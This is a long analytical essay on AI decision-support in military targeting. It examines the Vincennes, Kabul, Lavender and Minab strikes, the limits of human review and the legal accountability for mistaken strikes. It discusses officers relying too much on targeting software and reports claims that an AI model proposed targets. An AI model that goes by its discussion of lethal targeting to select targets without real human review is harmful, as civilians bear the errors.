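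The commission opened the hearing with a story about human judgement. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, two young men celebrating their brother's wedding fired a machine gun from a car near a squad led by Nick Ellison. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire.

Ellison had the authority to hold fire and stood close enough to see a face. An officer with the same authority who read "machine gun, vehicle, firing" on a card would not have seen it. The story therefore supports getting independent information to the person who decides more than it supports human judgement in general. It is also one good outcome that someone chose to tell, and another sergeant might have fired.

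A supervisor can also catch every mistake and still fail to prevent a great deal of harm. Feldstein noted that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm beforehand, the machine works within that limit. Shereshevsky argues that if staff working by hand find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day, an army can do far more damage without breaking the law. A reviewer who looks only for errors would approve all of these targets.

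### Would people do better on their own?

Staff without AI make terrible mistakes too, and a critic who counts the software's errors has to count these as well. The bombing of American soldiers on a ridge in Afghanistan in 2014 involved no targeting software. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Australian cadets also made many mistakes in clips with no AI labels.

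Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat. His example is a white van that matches a vague intelligence warning. If the van's movement is a good enough clue for a soldier, engineers could in principle build it into a model. If the situation is too unusual for the model, a tired soldier with a few seconds to decide may do no better. Santoro would have people decide in advance how many missed threats and wrongly attacked vans they will accept. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of strikes, instead of second-guessing each decision.

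He is right that someone has to choose between these errors, and that a lieutenant with ten seconds left is poorly placed to do it. But he assumes that the human has no more information than the system, and an officer who can telephone a patrol near the van does have more. Operators watching for unusual patterns would also miss an error caused by an old database entry, because the target would look normal. They would discover the error only when someone reported what the bomb had hit.

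Research on human-AI teams partly supports both sides. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In the one published comparison for Maven, human analysts recognised objects correctly more often than the software did, which is the more promising case for a team. If newer versions have overtaken the analysts, human review could now make recognition less accurate. It might still be useful for questions the software can't answer, such as who uses a building today.

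Software can also help by giving reviewers less to look at. In the illustration, ten people on duty around the clock have 14,400 minutes of reviewing time a day. That allows 86 seconds for each of the 10,000 objects, or almost 25 minutes for each of the 585 that the software flags. If they reviewed every object without the software and wrongly accepted 2 per cent of the ordinary ones, they would approve 198 wrong targets, twice as many as the careful reviewer who uses it. The gain lasts only if headquarters doesn't use the saved time to search more objects.

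A fair test would therefore compare people alone, the software alone and the two together, all at the speed of a real operation. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that testers need to examine the model along with its data, its interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does well in a quiet laboratory may do badly when an officer has to judge its output in seconds. The test should also run for weeks, with known mistakes planted among the software's target nominations, to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes once they have grown used to the software. Reviewers should face some of the planted mistakes while a senior officer is waiting for an answer.

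The Pentagon may already have a tool worth testing in this way. Shoker and Dorsey report the Pentagon's claim that its civilian protection centre developed a map layer for Maven with information about civilians, and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate this information by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. This layer could give a reviewer the independent source he lacks. Nobody outside the Pentagon has verified the claim, and faster validation doesn't show whether the schools on the map are in the right places.

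## What went wrong in known cases of mistaken strikes?

Militaries that killed civilians by mistake have often had evidence that could have stopped them. In 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS Vincennes had the correct altitude of the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down. In 2021 drones over Kabul filmed a child at the target two minutes before the launch. An American analyst noted changes at the site of a school in Minab, Iran, seven years before missiles hit it in 2026. The evidence either didn't reach the people who decided or didn't change their minds. Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza as suspected militants, raises a different problem, because officers say the army knew roughly how often the software was wrong and used it anyway.

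### A climbing airliner, reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

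Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use. But several crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought his equipment had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left it set to the airport's position while the Airbus flew away.

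The displays made an aircraft's height easy to get wrong. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position and heading, but not its height. An operator had to select the aircraft, read its height as a number on a small display, and compare several readings to see whether it was climbing, which a single reading of 9,000 feet could not show. Fogarty recommended adding height to the large screens.

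Later analysts proposed another explanation. When the Vincennes and a nearby ship combined their data, the system changed the Airbus's track number, and the old number was later reassigned to a distant aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read accurate data for the descending aircraft instead of the Airbus. Fogarty put more weight on stress and on what he called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the data to that expectation.

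Aegis measured the aircraft's height correctly, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues describe the case less exactly, as one in which a crew rejected a correct identification by the machine. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. A crew member checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. On the frigate USS Sides, Commander David Carlson had judged the aircraft harmless. He later recalled thinking that Rogers, with his more advanced ship, must know something he didn't.

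Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

American forces had hours to observe their target in Kabul before a drone strike on 29 August 2021. The missile hit a white Toyota in a family's courtyard and killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the same toll. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common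 cars in the city.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Staff watched his car by drone for about eight hours as he stopped at a building they linked to Islamic State, picked up colleagues and loaded containers. They thought the containers held explosives, but The New York Times later found security-camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water.

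What they saw would have suited a bomber, but it suited an aid worker just as well, so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Suppose the analysts started with a 1 per cent suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then saw six ordinary events. If each is equally likely for a bomber and an aid worker, the odds stay at 1 to 99. If the analysts wrongly treat each event as twice as likely for a bomber:

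odds = 1/99 × 2⁶ = 64 to 99, or about 39 per cent

More hours of video then make them more confident without making them any better informed.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but he said this was easy to miss in real time. Nobody in the room had the job of challenging the prevailing view, for example by asking how an aid worker's day would look from the air. Said recommended adding someone with that job.

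General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published its investigation. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to discipline nobody. The strike did lead to temporary changes. The Biden administration built up the Pentagon's capacity to prevent civilian harm in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

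No public account of the Kabul strike describes AI playing a role, so people running a slow process can also be confident and wrong.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to choose targets during the war in Gaza. All six could have been prosecuted for speaking openly, but their anonymity means outsiders can't check what each of them saw.

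The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using signs such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

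The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly. A random sample of 300 would give the rate to within about three and a half percentage points, so the main doubt is about how the checkers defined a militant and what evidence they had that each man was one. The rate also depends on the threshold, which the officers said commanders lowered when they wanted more targets.

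A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Some strikes reportedly killed only his relatives because he had left before the bombs fell. These errors came from outdated position reports, so even a perfect list of militants would not have prevented them.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of the law and the military's own rules.

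The two accounts overlap, because an officer can make the formal decision while the software in practice determines who dies. This happens if the officer checks only whether the target is male. The main dispute is over how much checking officers did. The military could help settle it by publishing how long officers spent on each file and what share of names they rejected.

The officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The military denied having such a policy and said it judged each strike individually. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports part of the officers' account. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack of 7 October 2023.

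The limits on bystander deaths may matter more than the error rate. In a list of 100 junior targets, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 10 people were listed by mistake. A limit of 15 bystander deaths per target would permit up to 1,500 other deaths. That is the maximum allowed, not an estimate of how many died, and it would be the same even if the software made no errors.

The officers doing the checks could have slowed this down, and so, especially, could the commanders who chose the threshold and the limits. Israel doesn't appear to have publicly disciplined anyone for its use of Lavender, though it dismissed two officers after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. Investigators in that case had one convoy, one set of recordings and a known chain of command, but the Lavender accounts describe a general practice and give few details that would let anyone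 trace a death to the approval of a specific strike.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran, found that two American Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. Bloomberg called the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by number of children killed.

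Published death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. Early reports, such as one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168, though news organisations disagree on whether that figure covers everyone killed or only the children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156 in April. That count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and one teacher's unborn child. It lists 73 of the pupils as boys, although many reports describe a girls' school.

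Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead in the Minab strike, at least 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to the Minab strike and one on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Subtracting the 22 deaths in Lamerd leaves 156 for Minab, so the mission probably used the prosecutor's count without confirming it separately. The safest summary is more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.

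The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the base. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the military's main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

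US Central Command then drew up the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). The Times later reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, which shows a football pitch that should also have been visible a year later. The staff may have had a poorer image, or one that was older than reported.

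A targeting officer would therefore probably have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility at precise coordinates, with nothing to suggest a school. The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles seem to have hit where planners aimed them. The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, planners had a recent claim about who was in the building, which gave them another reason to check it again before firing.

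The staff who maintained the database could have caught the error by acting on the analyst's note, and imagery specialists could have caught it by comparing the entry with a new picture. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might also have asked questions, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced it from 10 people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

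#### What is known about the part of AI

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site's old classification went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. They may have expected this because Palantir had advertised a targeting tool that could warn users about the age of intelligence, but no published evidence shows that the staff had this feature in mind.

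Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can help find such errors, and that Maven had not been doing this check when staff were relying on it.

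Nobody has shown publicly that an AI model ranked the school, wrote its description or recommended it without a person asking. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, Claude may not have handled the school's entry. The Arms Control Association reports that Maven could also propose which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, but it is not known whether it did so for the school.

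The officials cited by Bloomberg listed reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Some retellings go further, such as NDTV's, which says AI was "behind" the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. The fullest account of AI's role therefore comes from anonymous officials describing a report that the public can't read.

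#### Where the investigation stands

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then opened a fuller investigation. A US official told Cohen (2026, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that the investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

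After a notable strike, analysts usually review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened, but Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July. The official said the investigation was meant to replace it, while a source said both could have gone ahead together. Cohen's sources also say Central Command restricted what it learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake.

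In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November. Officials had described it as nearly complete for months, yet the Pentagon still called the investigation "ongoing", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would never start if the Pentagon did not declare the report complete.

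The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July President Donald Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the State Department rejected its report. In September Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that cited the school. House Republicans shut down an effort to impeach Hegseth on 10 November, according to Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*.

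### Did AI cause the deaths in Minab?

Crootof blames the Pentagon, not AI. She groups Minab with Kabul and the 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. On this reading, people left an old entry uncorrected and approved it, and Maven only passed it on. The entry's history supports her, because every review in the years after 2019 left the error in place, even though nobody was in a hurry.

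Mistaken strikes also happen without modern AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong, and the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

Critics of the software reply that an approval means little if the process leaves no time to examine the target. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An officer who thinks the software has already checked for outdated data has less reason to open a recent satellite image. The procedure still includes a human check, but the officer may only be confirming that the entry is complete.

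Time pressure in Minab was also largely a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't the same as responding to an attack. A slower check would have taken modest effort. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for 50 people. A second look at a new image might have been enough, since anyone who saw the pitch and the painted walls would have had reason to stop.

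The evidence so far fits a combination of the two readings. Old data put the school on the target list, and haste removed the last good chance to take it off. AI most likely contributed by making that haste possible and by giving some staff the false impression that the target had been checked. The strike could have happened without AI, as the Belgrade strike did. The unpublished report may show that AI played a larger or smaller role, particularly if it includes Maven's logs of who opened which image and when.

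### Bad data, misread displays, haste and lax rules

The four cases had different causes, which the table separates. The entries for Lavender follow the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | Bad data | Misread display | Haste | Lax rules | Part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No, the recorded height was right | Yes, and the screens made it easier | Yes, under four minutes during a fight | Not the main cause | None in the modern sense; an automated combat system supplied correct data |
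| Kabul, 2021 | Partly, a vague tip about a common car | Yes, staff misinterpreted the video | Some, from fear of another bomb | Unclear | None reported |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Yes, about 10% wrong names and some old locations | Little, because officers barely looked | Yes, about 20 seconds a name | Yes, high limits on civilian deaths | Central |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes, an entry years out of date | Not known | Yes, for a planned attack | Yes, weakened protection for civilians | Some staff relied on it too much; its exact part is unknown |

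Only some of these failures are failures of AI. If Lavender gave a high score to a man with no link to an armed group, that was a model error. An outdated database entry is a record-keeping failure, though the error is harder to spot once software copies the entry into a target file that looks current. Haste has both a technical and a human cause, because software makes 1,000 targets a day feasible and a commander or politician decides to strike that many.

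People alone set the rules for using force. Officials quoted in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said that before the Iran war, the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

The remedies differ as well. Showing an aircraft's height and whether it was climbing would have helped on the Vincennes but not in Minab, where a clear display could still have been wrong. Palantir's new checks might catch another building whose record is out of date, but they would have done little in Kabul, where staff had eight hours to watch live video.

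## Who is accountable when a decision made from a screen kills the wrong people?

Accountability for a mistaken strike can mean a prison sentence for one officer, reprimands for several or a government payment to the victims' families. Each requires different proof, so a finding that nobody committed a crime doesn't settle whether the state broke the law or whether an officer did his job badly. Honest mistakes in war rarely led to prosecution before militaries used AI, and software that recommends targets mostly changes what each person can claim to have known.

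### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who answers | What someone has to show | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | A person who ordered, carried out or knowingly helped an attack | Usually intent or knowledge, for example that he knew the victims were civilians | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | Prison |
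| State responsibility | A government | Its forces broke an international obligation, whether or not any one person is guilty | Compensation, an apology |
| Discipline or internal review | Members of the force | Someone broke an order or a procedure, or was careless | A reprimand, removal from a post, new training |

The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, led to no finding of a war crime. The US military disciplined sixteen service members and called the attack a "tragic accident", according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* reports that the military's investigation blamed human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures.

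Command responsibility is narrower in law than in everyday speech. A general may say he is responsible for everything his troops do, but a court can convict him under this rule only if his subordinates committed a crime. If the crew that fired made an honest mistake, there was no crime for him to prevent or punish. He could still be guilty of his own crime, for instance if he ordered the strike knowing the building was a school.

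A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that a state is always responsible for an autonomous weapon because a commander authorises its use. The article suggests treating the machine as an agent of the state only if armies field weapons that can rewrite their own rules. State responsibility is much easier to establish when targeting software waits for an officer's approval. Enforcing it is harder, because few courts can hear a claim against a government that doesn't consent, and a government can pay families without admitting liability, as the United States did after shooting down the Iranian airliner.

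### What an officer must do before a strike

The main duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes much the same duties.

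"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer whose troops are under rocket fire may be unable to wait for a second drone, but one working through a list of buildings that have stood for years usually can. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't choose a fast AI system that leaves less time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This is the organisation's reading of the law, not a court ruling, and it campaigns for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. The opposite reading would be odd, though, because an army could then reduce its duty to check by setting itself a higher daily number of targets.

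The duty can also be specific. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's information on a target is outdated, officers are expected to recheck it against National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The United States therefore seems to have had a feasible check for the school in Minab, but it would have worked only if someone had realised that the information was outdated.

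Lawyers judge an attack by what a "reasonable commander" would have done with the information available at the time. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, a United Nations tribunal considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace the idea back to the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. While retreating through northern Norway in 1944, Rendulic had his troops destroy houses and towns because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they never did. The judges acquitted him of this charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary, though they convicted him of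 other crimes.

The standard protects officers from being judged in hindsight, but it also requires them to make reasonable use of the information they have. An officer who approves a target without opening a photograph that is one click away may not have met that requirement.

### Why an honest mistake is usually no crime

For most war crimes, a prosecutor has to prove intent or knowledge. An officer who bombs a furniture shop because he believes it is a missile store doesn't intend to kill the customers. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means that the accused lacked that intent or knowledge. So an honest mistake may not be a war crime even if it was careless, although the more careless it was, the harder it is to believe that it was honest. The carelessness may still breach Article 57 of Additional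 Protocol I, make the state responsible and justify discipline. Some courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes, and American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

An AI recommendation doesn't change this structure. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that an operator who strikes a wrongly identified target still meant to strike that target. A court has to decide whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake, given its known limits. An officer has a good defense for trusting a classifier in the desert where engineers tested it, but not for trusting it in a snowy town after a warning that it fails in snow.

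Antonio Coco, a legal scholar, examines how automation bias affects an operator's criminal responsibility. The bias could help the defence by explaining why an intelligent officer sincerely believed a wrong label, but it could help the prosecution if the officer's training had warned him about it and he made no effort to resist it.

*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. Heller argues that an accident is not a war crime when a soldier causes it, so a similar accident involving AI creates no new problem unless the gap in accountability grows. He is right about a single strike, but the number of strikes also matters. If staff working by hand hit 20 targets a day and get 5 per cent wrong, they hit one wrong person or building a day. If AI lets them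 hit 500 a day and get 2 per cent wrong, they hit ten, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake, and perhaps none of those errors is a crime.

A known error rate makes the claim of an honest mistake weaker. Suppose a commander knows that about 10 of every 100 names on a list are wrong, as Israeli officers said of Lavender, but not which ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 strikes include at least one wrong person is:

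1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997 per cent

The commander can truthfully say of each strike that the target was probably a militant, but he can't say that he expected no mistaken deaths across the campaign. The Rome Statute counts awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as knowledge, so a prosecutor would want the judges to consider the whole campaign, while the defence would want them to consider each strike separately. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

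### Can a death be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame a machine's operator or maker because that person could have predicted and controlled what it did. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns and changes its behaviour in use, so it is unfair to blame anyone for what it does.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine, and found a problem with blaming each. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could make unexpected choices. The commander didn't choose the target, so blaming him seems unfair. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires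 that someone be responsible for each death.

Both arguments depend on a machine that acts without anyone deciding what it should do in the particular case. According to public accounts, Maven and Lavender propose targets that a person then approves. Trabucco and Larsen therefore conclude that a commander can't escape liability by saying that the software recommended the target. But identifying who approved a target doesn't show that the person had a guilty mind. An officer may have had full authority to refuse but no way of knowing that he should. With decision-support software, then, the accountability gap arises mainly because the person who decided may have lacked the knowledge that criminal law requires.

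Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. Commanders choose to use a tool, set its limits and accept its risks, so they are accountable for its use. He compares them to a ship's captain whom the US Navy relieves of command after her crew causes a collision, even though she was asleep at the time.

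The comparison works well for discipline, but losing a command is not a criminal conviction, and the navy can remove the captain without proving that she knew about the danger. Filler's argument also fits a general who selects a system and decides how many targets it should produce better than a captain who finds the system already installed on his screen, because the general has made more of the choices. Trabucco and Larsen would have the captain stop using the system as soon as he has reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if his superiors have ordered its use. This duty is demanding because he may never learn how many of last month's targets were wrong.

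Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to make sure the software was properly developed and tested, much as he must train soldiers, and could be guilty if he should have known it would cause unlawful deaths. This would lower what prosecutors must prove from knowledge to something closer to negligence.

However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one because it has no intent. To apply the proposal, judges would have to pretend that the software had committed a crime, and the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Legislatures could avoid this problem by creating a separate offence of recklessly fielding a dangerous targeting system.

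Other lawyers have proposed strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or negligence. Some rely on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that made members of a joint criminal plan liable for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy answer that even this doctrine required the crime to be foreseeable, that the ICC has not applied it and that the Cambodian war crimes court rejected it. Strict liability also seems a poor fit for prison sentences. It would suit compensation better, since a victim's family needs help whatever the officer was thinking.

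### When the nearest operator takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

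A good test of the idea is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly. The driver was a convenient person to blame, but she was also partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone.

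An artillery targeter who clicks "accept" on hundreds of nominations is in a similar position. His name is in the log, he is junior, and investigators can describe his mistake in one sentence. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) gives three tests of whether he had real control: whether he could explain why the system recommended the target, had enough time to assess it, and was free to reject it. If he lacked that control because his headquarters gave him 20 seconds per target, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

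The known cases only partly support Elish's worry. After the Kabul drone strike and the downing of the Iranian airliner, the US military punished no one, junior or senior. People may have blamed junior staff informally, but often no one was formally punished. Filler warns that operators may be held liable without having the power to intervene, while senior leaders plead ignorance in what he calls "moral car washing".

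Records can make either outcome harder to defend. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a system that stores the information people considered and the options they rejected gives investigators more to work with than memory does. If investigators can see in the log that an officer approved 40 targets in ten minutes, they can also see that somebody sent them to him that quickly. But Filler stresses that being able to trace a decision does not by itself hold anyone accountable for it. Someone still has to read the log, and the military that carried out the strike usually decides who may see it.

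### Is a displayed symbol the same as knowledge?

A commander whose map shows every soldier and every alert has more information than one with only a radio, but that extra information may not count as knowledge in the legal sense. It depends on whether the case is about what he knew of the target or of his subordinates' crimes.

Suppose the commander approves a strike beside a clinic marked on his map with a small symbol. To convict him of intentionally attacking the clinic, a prosecutor would have to show that he was aware of it. Judges might infer this from the symbol's presence on his screen, but he may never have noticed it, and the strength of the inference depends on what else the log contains. Courts don't seem to have ruled on a case like this, so the table is a reasoned guess.

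| What the log shows | Did he know of the clinic? | Was he careless? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic was on a map layer that he had switched off | Probably not, unless he switched it off to avoid seeing it | Perhaps, if procedure required the layer |
| The symbol was one of 300 on the screen | Not on this evidence alone | Depends on its size, its distance from the target and the time he had |
| He zoomed in on the clinic for 40 seconds | Very likely | Almost certainly |
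| An alert named the clinic and he dismissed it | Likely, unless he dismissed hundreds that day without reading them | Yes, though a flood of false alerts would shift some blame to the designers |

A commander who didn't look has less protection under the rules on subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers superiors who "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, as quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a superior needs only "some general information in his possession" that would put him on notice of possible unlawful acts, according to *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from IRMCT, the tribunal's successor court. In the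 Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the tribunal's appeals judges added that he need not have read the information.

The Rome Statute goes further. Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty if he "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about his troops' crimes (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). ICC judges have read this as requiring commanders to take active steps to find out what their troops are doing. An unread alert that soldiers were shooting prisoners could therefore count against a commander much as an unread report on his desk would.

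The number of alerts complicates the comparison, because no commander can investigate 1,500 of them in a day. In the trial of Radovan Karadžić, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that judges must consider the superior's specific situation at the time, according to Case Matrix Network. A fair court would want to know how prominent the warning was, how many others competed with it and whether the commander had staff to read them. It would also have to resist hindsight, because investigators who study a still image of the screen already know which of the 300 symbols mattered.

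A commander can learn little about a soldier's conduct from his position. If a map shows that a squad spent 40 minutes at a farmhouse, the soldiers may have been resting, searching it or killing the family. If someone later reports a killing there, the commander can use the track to tell which squad to investigate. Tracking may therefore expand his duty to punish crimes more than his ability to foresee them.

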